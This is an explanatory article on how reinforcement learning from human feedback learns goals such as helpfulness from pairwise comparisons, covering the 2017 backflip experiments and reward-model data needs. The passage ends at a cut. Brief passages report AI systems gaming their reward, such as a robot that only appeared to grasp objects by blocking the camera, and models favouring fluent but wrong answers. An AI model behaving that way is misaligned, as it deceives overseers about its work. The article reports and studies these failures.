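# Learning complex concepts such as helpfulness from pairwise human comparisons: data needs and generalisation

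## Learning a goal from comparisons, and what makes helpfulness hard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches a machine a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. People look at two things the machine has done and pick the better one. A computer fits a scoring rule to those choices, and the machine then practises until its behaviour scores well. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips, with 900 human judgements collected in under an hour. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, closed with the hope that such training might one day serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

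By 2022 AI companies were using nearly the same method to train chat assistants to be helpful, a broader goal than doing a backflip. A backflip is a single movement, and anyone watching can tell whether it succeeded. But a helpful answer may be a corrected paragraph, a piece of computer code or a question back to the user, and whether it helps depends on who asked and why.

### The training loop

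Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores the machine's behaviour. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. For scrambling an egg, an example from Christiano and colleagues, someone would have to write a formula that computes the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. Demonstrations help only when a person can perform the task, which excludes many tasks for robots with bodies unlike ours. A person also cannot score every attempt, because training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses a small number of human judgements to train a model that predicts them, and the model's predictions supply the reward.

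1. The policy acts. The policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that turns situations or prompts into actions or answers. A robot policy moves joints; a language model, which is a program that produces text, answers a request.
2. A rater compares two results and picks the better one. Each such judgement is a comparison, and the recorded result is its label.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which takes in a piece of behaviour and puts out a score. Some papers use the name "preference model".
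4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on those scores. The policy makes many attempts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. No person takes part in this step.

Then the policy, now somewhat better, supplies new behaviour for raters to compare.

In the robot experiments, raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each. They could choose one, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers excluded the pair. For assistants, raters compare answers during a conversation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic paid online workers to write to a language model about anything they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two answers, picked the more helpful and honest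 one, and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

One reason to ask for comparisons instead of marks out of ten is that Christiano and colleagues found people compared clips far more consistently than they scored them. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert points out that judging two answers is also much easier than writing a good one, and that developers use preferences where no answer is simply correct. For example, there is no correct answer to which of two poems about a goldfish is better.

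### From choices to scores

Each label records only that a rater preferred response A to response B. To turn these labels into scores, most RLHF work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is a logistic (S-shaped) function of A's score minus B's.

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

The difference between two responses' reward-model scores gives the chance that a rater prefers one to the other. If the scores are equal, the chance is even. The rater picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other in the same way, and one point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

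Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from the raters' choices. The reward model starts with poor scores. For each comparison, the computer calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. It then adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that the rater picks A | Penalty if the rater picks A | Penalty if the rater picks B |
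|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A confident wrong prediction incurs a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. If raters pick A over B in 73 cases out of 100, the average penalty is smallest when A scores one point higher than B, so the fitted gap reflects how often raters agree. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. A score of 4 on its own therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good.

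The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and researchers can test it on comparisons held out from the fitting. Bai and colleagues found that when they fitted a reward model to helpfulness comparisons alone, its predicted probabilities closely matched how often raters chose each response. Christiano and colleagues had adjusted the formula for human error by assuming that raters answer at random one time in ten, which caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the gap in reward.

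A chess player has a rating only after playing some games, but a reward model computes its score from the content of the behaviour. It can therefore score an answer that no rater has ever compared with anything. This makes the method practical, but it is also the source of most of the doubt about it, because the formula doesn't guarantee that the score is right.

### Three further terms

KL divergence measures how far a trained policy's answers have moved from those of its starting policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point, but Bai and colleagues used a multiplier of only 0.001, which usually lowered the reward by less than a tenth of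 a point.

Best-of-N uses a reward model without further training the policy. The policy generates N answers to the same request, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Bai and colleagues, who call this rejection sampling, mostly set N to 16.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a reward model was trained on and those it has to score. The requests may change, or the answers may. Training the policy is enough to change the answers, because as the policy improves, it starts to write answers unlike the ones raters compared.

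### How the two goals differ

The backflip task involves one robot, one simulator and one instruction, but an assistant's tasks are not limited in this way. Bai and colleagues chose conversation as their setting because people can put almost any text task into it. They trained the policy on about 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model, which together are still only a sample of what people ask. Raters had compared no answers to the model-written prompts, nearly three quarters of the total, so the training signal there depended entirely on how well the reward model generalised from comparisons on other prompts.

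Judging helpfulness also takes longer than judging the clips in the 2017 experiments, where raters needed three to five seconds for an average pair. Sometimes it also requires knowledge of the subject. In an example from the instructions that Bai and colleagues gave their raters, someone asks how to introduce a new dog to the household cat. One answer states that 70% of owners with several pets have this trouble and recommends feeding the animals side by side at every meal. The answer reads well, but the statistic is invented and the advice is wrong. A rater who has never kept animals would have to suspect the errors and then look them up. Checking an answer to a tax question or a long piece of code could take an hour.

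People mostly agree on whether a robot has fallen on its head, but they disagree more about what is helpful, even when they work on helpfulness every day. Anthropic's researchers and their raters picked the same answer only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The difference that most affects the method is that height, a full rotation and an upright landing improve every backflip, while hardly any feature improves every answer. The raters' instructions in Bai and colleagues recommend empathy when someone describes a difficult personal situation, and a short answer without extra chat when someone wants something practical, so whether warmth improves an answer depends on the request.

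The most helpful answer to a medical question can depend on who is asking. A patient who asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, needs to hear in ordinary words that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, that they should speak to a doctor or pharmacist before taking it, and which symptoms call for urgent help. A doctor with the same question probably wants the size of the risk, the alternatives and what to monitor. The doctor would find the patient's answer too basic, while the doctor's answer might leave the patient unsure whether to take the tablet.

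HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions, builds this dependence into its marking. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and avoiding technical jargon can be one of them, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that the test has 5,000 conversations, some with members of the public and some with health professionals, and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. One of the test's seven themes is fitting the answer to the reader's expertise.

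Suppose patients send the ibuprofen question 73% of the time, doctors send it the rest of the time, and everyone picks the answer written for them. If the data include the question and the two answers but not who asked, the reward model's best-fitting scores under the Bradley–Terry formula put the plain answer one point ahead. A policy trained on those scores will favour the plain answer for everyone, including doctors. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not remove it.

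### What early assistant work meant by "helpful"

Someone still has to decide what raters should look for. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an earlier Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and briefly explained each term. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can, unless the task is harmful, and asks for missing details. Ideally, it also redirects ill-informed requests. For example, it would suggest a better approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, a notation very close to the machine's own code.

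These notes include both doing what a person asks and steering them away from it, and the two can conflict. An appendix to the same paper sets a more ambitious standard, that a helpful assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests. It then lists open questions, including whether the standard should be people's actual preferences, their idealised preferences or their wellbeing, whose interests count, and how to combine the interests of several people. Askell and colleagues described their criteria as "at least somewhat subjective" and left responsibility for the definition with whoever deploys the system.

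In April 2022, Bai and colleagues mostly left helpfulness undefined and let raters interpret it as they saw fit. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Their reasoning is sound but incomplete. They argued that human feedback has its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise, and a strict written definition would lose part of that advantage.

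The raters combined their own intuition with guidance from the researchers, who told them that lying is not helpful, asked them to picture the help that a friend or an expert would give, and discussed difficult cases with them on a shared message channel. When the researchers first reviewed the workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. A reward model fitted to such labels learns what those raters judged to be helpful, given the guidance and time they had.

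Whether learning from comparisons can work for helpfulness, as it did for the backflip, depends partly on how many comparisons are needed. The backflip took 900, but it is a single movement, and it is not obvious how many would cover requests that vary endlessly. It also depends on how good the judgements must be when raters lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, or disagree about what a good one looks like. Finally, it depends on how well the learned score generalises to requests that no rater saw, and to answers that a policy has learned to write because they score well.

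## Simulated robots and Atari games: what the 2017 experiments showed

Christiano and colleagues ran most of their experiments on standard benchmarks that already had a programmed reward, such as a game's score. They hid this reward from the policy, trained the policy on comparisons alone, and then used the hidden reward to measure how well the policy did. This shows how close training on comparisons can come to achieving a known goal. They also taught three behaviours for which the benchmarks had no reward, including the backflip.

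### How the experiments worked

The benchmarks were eight tasks for simulated robots and seven Atari video games. The researchers removed anything besides the human comparisons that might reveal the goal. They blacked out the score on screen, and they let the robot simulations continue when a robot fell over, because restarting would have signalled that falling was bad.

Hired contractors did most of the rating. They read a short description of each task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. For the Hopper, the robot that later learned the backflip, their instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. Before rating an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. On every task, they were to judge only what happened in the clip. An experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of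 human time.

A robot clip of 1.5 seconds contains 15 to 60 time steps. The reward model scores each step separately, and the clip's score is the sum. A single choice between two clips can therefore teach the model a reward for every moment of behaviour, which the reinforcement-learning algorithm needs. The sums enter the Bradley–Terry formula, with the one-in-ten allowance for random answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = summed score of A − summed score of B

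People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is clearly better. Under the unadjusted formula, one slip on a pair whose scores differ by 8 adds a penalty of about 8. With the allowance, the penalty for any label is at most 3, so a few slips distort the fitted scores less.

The researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels, and rewarded the policy with the average of their normalised scores. The models tend to disagree where the labels give little guidance, so the researchers drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent the rater the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

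They also spread the comparisons throughout training. In the robot tasks, a quarter came from an untrained policy making random movements. They collected the rest from the policy as it improved, at a gradually falling rate.

### Results on the benchmarks

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight robot tasks. The researchers also ran versions with a simulated rater, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, it took between one and two human labels to match one simulated label. But human labels did better on Ant, a walking robot, apparently because the researchers asked raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which gave the policy a useful intermediate goal.

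The evidence from human raters is more limited than the evidence from simulated ones. Each human result on the robot tasks comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of five runs. For two of the eight robot tasks, one of the researchers labelled the comparisons because the team was short of time.

The Atari results were mixed, although the researchers collected 5,500 human labels for each game, nearly eight times as many as for a robot task. Training on 3,300 perfectly consistent simulated labels matched or came close to training on the real score in BeamRider and Pong, but in Space Invaders and Breakout the policy improved substantially and never caught up. Human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better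 than training on the real score. A policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car in Enduro, but raters gave credit for any progress towards passing one, so the policy could learn before it first overtook a car.

The clearest failure was Qbert, in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour. With human labels, the policy never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge.

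A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), partly supports that explanation. It combined up to 6,800 labels per game with recordings of an expert player. In Qbert, the reward model fitted to human labels missed fine differences within a clip, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, but its total over 1,000 steps followed the true score well. With simulated raters, 1,100 labels plus the expert's recordings produced a better Qbert player than 6,800 labels without the recordings. Confusing clips were therefore probably only part of the difficulty, and the policy may also have needed help to reach situations worth comparing.

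The follow-up also weakens the case for the kind of human guidance that helped in Enduro. Its raters tended to prefer clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that these preferences often trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

### Three behaviours without a programmed reward

The Hopper learned to backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons. The Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg after 800. Each took under an hour of human time. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught a policy to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of the time, but changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

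The researchers themselves gave the feedback for all three behaviours. They knew exactly what they wanted and how the algorithm would use their answers, so these numbers probably reflect better labelling than a contractor would provide. The behaviours had no hidden reward to measure success against, and the evidence consists of videos.

According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the Hopper practised for about 70 simulated hours while its rater worked for less than an hour. Members of the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. That reward worked, but they found the resulting flip much less elegant than the one learned from human comparisons.

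An independent programmer later reproduced the Enduro result with human labels. According to the project's GitHub page, *learning from human preferences*, the programmer spent about an hour on the first 500 comparisons, then continued to label clips during another hour of training. The reproduction omitted several parts of the original method, including the ensemble, so the result doesn't seem to depend on them.

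### Why so few labels were enough

The goals were mathematically simple. In the robot tasks, the true reward was at most a quadratic function of quantities such as position and speed, and Christiano and colleagues note that a simpler way of learning the reward would have worked if these had been the only tasks. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that the reward for Half-Cheetah is essentially a weighted sum of the robot's measurements and movements.

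Eleven numbers describe the Hopper's state and three describe its action. A quadratic formula in these 14 numbers has 119 coefficients that can affect a comparison, so 700 labels supply about six per coefficient. The reward model was a general neural network with no quadratic formula built in, so its task was harder than this rough count suggests, but it still had little to learn. The hand-written backflip reward also fits on one line. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height, its backward speed and the effort in its joints.

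The Atari reward models worked from screen images instead of 14 numbers, which may partly explain why they needed more labels and did less well.

Each reward model was also used for only one task in one environment, so it never had to score a different robot or a different game. In Enduro, the programmer who reproduced the result noticed that the comparisons covered almost every position a car could take on the track. That makes it hard to tell how much the reward model had generalised rather than memorised examples. The trouble with changing backgrounds suggests that the reward model could fail when something unrelated to the goal changes.

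Good behaviour from the policy does not prove that the reward model captured the goal. Using simulated raters, McKinney and colleagues found that a new policy trained from scratch on a learned reward could fail in the same environment, even though the policy trained alongside that reward had done well.

Finally, success was visible within a clip. A rater can see in a second or two whether a robot is moving right or a ship has been hit, without knowing what came before or after. The method could go wrong even on a simple physical task if the view hid something important. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team corrected this by adding thick white lines to help raters judge depth.

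Scoring each moment separately works when each moment can be good or bad on its own, as when a robot moves forward. It works less well for tasks that require counting. In a *Preference Transformer* (2023) experiment, the simulated robot Hopper learned a double backflip from 300 human comparisons when the reward model used the sequence of earlier moments. It failed when the model scored each moment alone, because the reward then couldn't depend on the number of rotations.

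### What happened without each part of the method

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. All the ablations used simulated raters, with 700 labels for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game.

The most instructive ablation used only labels collected at the start, from an untrained policy. The reward models then captured only part of the true reward, and policies trained on them sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

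An untrained Pong player presumably misses the ball often and rarely wins a point, so early clips provide little evidence about winning. A policy that never misses soon reaches situations those clips didn't cover. Christiano and colleagues concluded that raters need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains, and later work on language models studied the same question.

Comparing single frames instead of clips worked much worse on the robot tasks, and the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed a moment to understand even a short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this no longer took up most of the rating time.

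"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested training the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

Choosing questions by disagreement had less effect than one might expect, and on some tasks performance was worse than with random choice. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it for Atari because it brought no improvement. Using simulated raters, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found in *PEBBLE* that it helped on a complex four-legged robot but not on simpler ones. Research on better methods continues. In simulation, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) report gains of up to 30.8% over a standard method when questions are few (*Asking Smarter Questions*).

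### The backflip with 350 annotations

In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) taught the Hopper to backflip with one video and 350 human ratings instead of comparisons. A person watched a clip of about 0.3 seconds from the video beside the robot's attempt at the same moment and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict the rating, and the prediction served as the reward.

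The team also gave the 2017 method 350 comparisons, and it produced one backflip in eight seconds, while their own method produced two. This is weak evidence that video is better, because they report only one result for each method and a five-point rating can carry more information than a choice between two clips. Their video also showed a Hopper that had learned to backflip from a hand-written reward, so someone had already solved the task. A second version avoided this by using a YouTube video of a person, and it also produced a backflip, from 365 ratings.

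Lee and colleagues first let the robot explore without human feedback, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar positions, so that the first clips shown to the rater were varied. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the rater choose which groups of clips to compare, and turned each choice between two groups into several pairwise preferences.

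| Experiment | Human feedback | Additional help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 900 comparisons | None | Repeated backflips |
| Gandhi and colleagues, using the 2017 method | 350 comparisons | None | One backflip in eight seconds |
| Gandhi and colleagues, using their own method | 350 similarity ratings | One video | Two backflips in eight seconds |
| Lee and colleagues | 50 comparisons | Exploration before any feedback | Backflip |
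| *Preference Transformer* | 300 comparisons | Reward model that takes in earlier moments | Double backflip |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | 1,032 preferences, several from each choice | Rater selects groups of clips | Double backflip |

These experiments differ in too many ways to rank fairly, but they used between 50 and 900 labels for a single backflip, so learning the concept doesn't always take 900. The number depends on how varied the clips are and how much the system has learned before anyone gives feedback. More recent experiments with human feedback on simulated robots have used similar numbers of labels. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), for instance, five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons for the single task of opening a window, and the system started from a rough hand-written reward.

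### What the researchers claimed and what they hoped for

Christiano and colleagues claimed that using a separate reward model cut the amount of behaviour people needed to judge by a factor of roughly a thousand, which made human feedback affordable for the reinforcement-learning systems of the time. They estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per label. The computing for one training run cost about $25. Since the two costs were already similar, they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. This argument depends on raters needing only a few seconds per label.

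"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cautiously describes its results as a step towards using the method on complex real-world tasks. It closes with the hope that, in the long run, learning a task from human preferences will be no harder than learning it from a programmed reward, so that the technology can serve complex human values. None of the experiments tested that hope, because every goal they taught was a way of moving or of playing a game.

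## Language models: how many comparisons have been used and what each increase bought

In 2018, Amanda Askell gave a talk at EA Global in London about how AI systems might learn human values from people's answers to questions. She said that with the techniques of the time, nobody could rule out needing "millions to tens of millions of short interactions from humans". She later became first author of Anthropic's 2021 paper on helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

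Askell reasoned that a system learning values would need a great many answers if it learned at a similar rate to other systems. Simple image classifiers train on thousands of pictures. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, played nearly 5 million games against itself, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 180 years of play per day.

The estimate was cautious, and it covered human values in general, a wider goal than helpfulness in a chat. Narrow goals needed far less data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, taught a language model to write cheerfully with 5,000 human choices. For a general assistant, Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes from a public forum instead of paid raters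 to reach 15 million pairs of answers, well inside Askell's range. At that scale, their reward models became better at spotting flawed answers but no better at predicting which answers people like.

### Why a pretrained language model needs fewer labels

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, a reward model for an assistant begins as a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Developers replace the last layer, which makes this prediction, with one that outputs a single score. They then train the network on comparisons.

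The new layer is small. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The model summarises each text as 1,280 numbers, and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them. The weights start at random, so all 1,280 have to be learned from the labels. With 5,000 labels, that is about four per new weight, compared with six per coefficient for the simulated Hopper by the same rough count. Fitting also adjusts the rest of the network, but that part is already trained.

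Askell's talk gives the example of the rule "do not harm someone needlessly", which most people understand. Pushing a person over while shaking their hand breaks the rule, but pushing them out of the path of a car does not. A system that had to learn the rule from labels alone would first have to learn what harm is, then what makes it needless. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of accidents, rescues and assaults, and a model that predicts such text well must already treat the two pushes differently. It then needs the labels mostly to learn which of the distinctions it already makes should raise the score.

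Askell expected that some questions would be unnecessary. She pointed out that once a system has learned that people eat a limited amount at a meal, nobody needs to ask whether they would prefer an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs. She hoped debates between AI systems would reveal such general reasons. Language models now learn many of them in pretraining, before anyone labels a comparison.

Askell and Geoffrey Irving had already described this division of labour in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They proposed adding text from books and the internet to the human answers, because people are slow and expensive compared with computers. Ideally, a model would learn patterns about the world from the text, and learn from the human data which of them are good.

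Comparison datasets are much smaller than the text used for pretraining. Even the 15 million pairs in WorldPM amount to about 30 billion tokens, or pieces of words, while pretraining routinely uses trillions.

### Evidence that comparisons select existing concepts

The style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues fit this account well. The policy continued passages from novels, and raters chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one experiment and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After training on 5,000 such choices, the policy beat the original language model in 88% of contexts for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using four times as many labels made almost no difference. Ziegler and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which models trained only to predict text learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. The original model had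 apparently already learned concepts like cheerfulness, so the policy needed labels only to learn which one raters wanted.

In a side experiment for WorldPM, Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to find pairs where its scores contradicted the forum vote, because they suspected that many votes were noise. They then trained a new reward model on only those pairs. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it chose the better answer only 16% to 20% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Reversing all its choices would give 80% to 84%, close to the 84% to 86% from training on pairs where the vote and the existing reward model agreed.

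Training on the contradicting votes therefore produced nearly the same ordering, but reversed. This makes more sense if the network already contains something like a scale from worse to better answers, and the labels determine which end counts as good, than if the labels had to build up a concept of quality from nothing. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the existing reward model had sorted the pairs, so its scoring shaped both sets.

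Developers can also add a training stage between pretraining and training on paid human comparisons. Askell and colleagues (2021) first trained their reward models on forum votes and found that they then needed fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy. Bai and colleagues adopted this procedure. Wang and colleagues note that the original test used only about 5,000 human comparisons and measured accuracy on more data of the same kind.

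### When labels select what raters approve of

Selecting a concept with a few thousand labels is efficient only if the labels select the right one. Suppose the more accurate answer also sounds more authoritative in 950 out of 1,000 comparisons. Those 950 labels support both concepts equally, so only the other 50 can separate accuracy from an authoritative tone. If raters overlook the error in 30 of those 50 and choose the more authoritative answer, the data as a whole favour tone.

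After their work on style, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, with up to 60,000 human choices for each. The resulting policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries. Raters nevertheless preferred these summaries to ones written by people, in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. They liked the first three sentences of the source slightly better than the policies' summaries.

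Copied summaries were more often accurate. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 accurate on one dataset and 29 of 30 on the other, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. They instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. They suspect that some raters used copying as a shortcut, since a copied sentence is easy to check, and they acknowledge a mismatch between the quality they wanted the policy to learn and the quality that raters judged.

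Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons written to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their largest model chose the better answer in 86% of cases, above the average of 75% that another team reported for people. In its three most confident mistakes, it chose a fluent, thorough but subtly wrong answer over an admission of ignorance.

In the worst case, someone asks how US presidential elections work. One answer apologises and suggests a web search. The other gives a polished account of the Electoral College but wrongly gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward model scored the second answer much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, and the reward model had trained only on answers from language models, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the failure. But the raters had a similar weakness, often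 preferring answers with web addresses that didn't work.

### Values left over from pretraining

The base model can also contribute preferences that no rater expressed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They gave each reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer.

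In earlier work with the same method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. On 27 positively worded versions of the question, Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negatively worded versions, such as ones asking for the worst thing ever. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before training on instructions or preferences.

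To see whether more labelled pairs would close the gap, the researchers trained reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. They used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from one dataset, or 77,000 from another. In the run with 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed quickly but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to close most of the gap.

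Even that number was not always enough. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, the gap between Qwen and the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though this may be because that team's training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

These tests used one-word answers to abstract questions, and nobody yet knows how much the difference matters when a reward model scores a page of practical advice. Ordinary comparisons rarely involve a choice between love and freedom, so the labels probably left the base model's tendency in place because they contained little information about it. Enough labels to teach a style may be far too few to override a preference inherited from the base model. For helpfulness, this could matter most in requests that raters seldom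 make.

### What more labels bought

| Study and task | Labels | Size of language model | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 to 20,000 choices among four texts | 774 million parameters | Almost none above 5,000 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 15,000 to 60,000 choices among four texts | 774 million | 60,000 beat 15,000 in 79% of cases but lost to 30,000 in 60% |
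| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 15,000 to 60,000 choices among four texts | 774 million | 60,000 beat 30,000 in 62% of cases but lost to 15,000 in 53% |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness | Up to about 140,000 comparisons | 13 million to 52 billion | Roughly equal gains in accuracy for each doubling |
| Wang and colleagues, forum answers | Up to 15 million pairs inferred from votes | 1.5 billion to 72 billion | Steady gains, limited gains or none, depending on the test |

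Label counts are not strictly comparable. When a rater picks the best of four texts, we can infer that the rater prefers that text to each of the other three, so 5,000 choices contain 15,000 pairwise results. Ziegler and colleagues showed four texts at a time so that the rater had to read the opening passage only once per set.

Ziegler and colleagues also ran the cheerfulness task with a simulated rater that chose according to a sentiment classifier's scores. A smaller model, with 124 million parameters, needed between 20,000 and 60,000 simulated choices to do nearly as well as direct training on the classifier's score. Matching the classifier closely therefore took more labels than satisfying people who wanted cheerful text. In 77% of contexts, human raters preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices to one trained on the classifier, which had learned from Amazon reviews.

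The results for summaries are hard to interpret. On Reddit posts, human raters preferred a policy trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this to noise, because they could do only a few training runs with human raters and results vary between runs. They also scored the summaries automatically, by counting words and phrases shared with a human-written summary, and concluded that increasing the number of labels up to 60,000 brought significant gains on both datasets. This holds for Reddit posts, where the average score rose from 10.1 with 15,000 labels to 11.2 with 60,000. On news articles, however, the policy with 15,000 labels scored highest of the three, at 29.6, compared with 28.7 for the policy with 60,000.

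The results from Bai and colleagues are more regular, partly because they measured the reward model itself instead of a policy trained on it. They trained reward models of seven sizes, each about four times as large as the one before. Each model went through the comparisons only once, so its accuracy after a given number of comparisons is roughly what a dataset of that size would achieve. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of both the number of comparisons and the size of the model.

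On such a line, going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises accuracy as much as going from 70,000 to 140,000, which takes seven times as many additional comparisons. The trend was more consistent for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the two together, and a set of summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020 followed a more complicated pattern.

About 57% of the time, the resulting assistant's own raters preferred its answers to those of professional writers hired to play the assistant. Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result, which they do not consider representative of performance on real tasks. Still, a little over 160,000 comparisons, about a sixth of the lowest figure in Askell's range, were enough for a broadly useful assistant.

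### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Paying people for 15 million comparisons would be very expensive, so Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University took their data from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. They paired two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, adding one vote if the asker had accepted the answer. Users may not have compared the two answers side by side, so each label is inferred from the behaviour of many users.

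A model with 7 billion parameters reached 84.4% accuracy on RewardBench when trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, compared with 77.0% for the same number of pairs from Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Pairs in which one answer led by one or two votes predicted human preferences about as well as pairs with a lead of eleven or more.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on all 15 million pairs. They measured progress by the Bradley–Terry penalty on comparisons from other sources, where a lower penalty meant better predictions. They divided the tests into three groups, whose results differed sharply.

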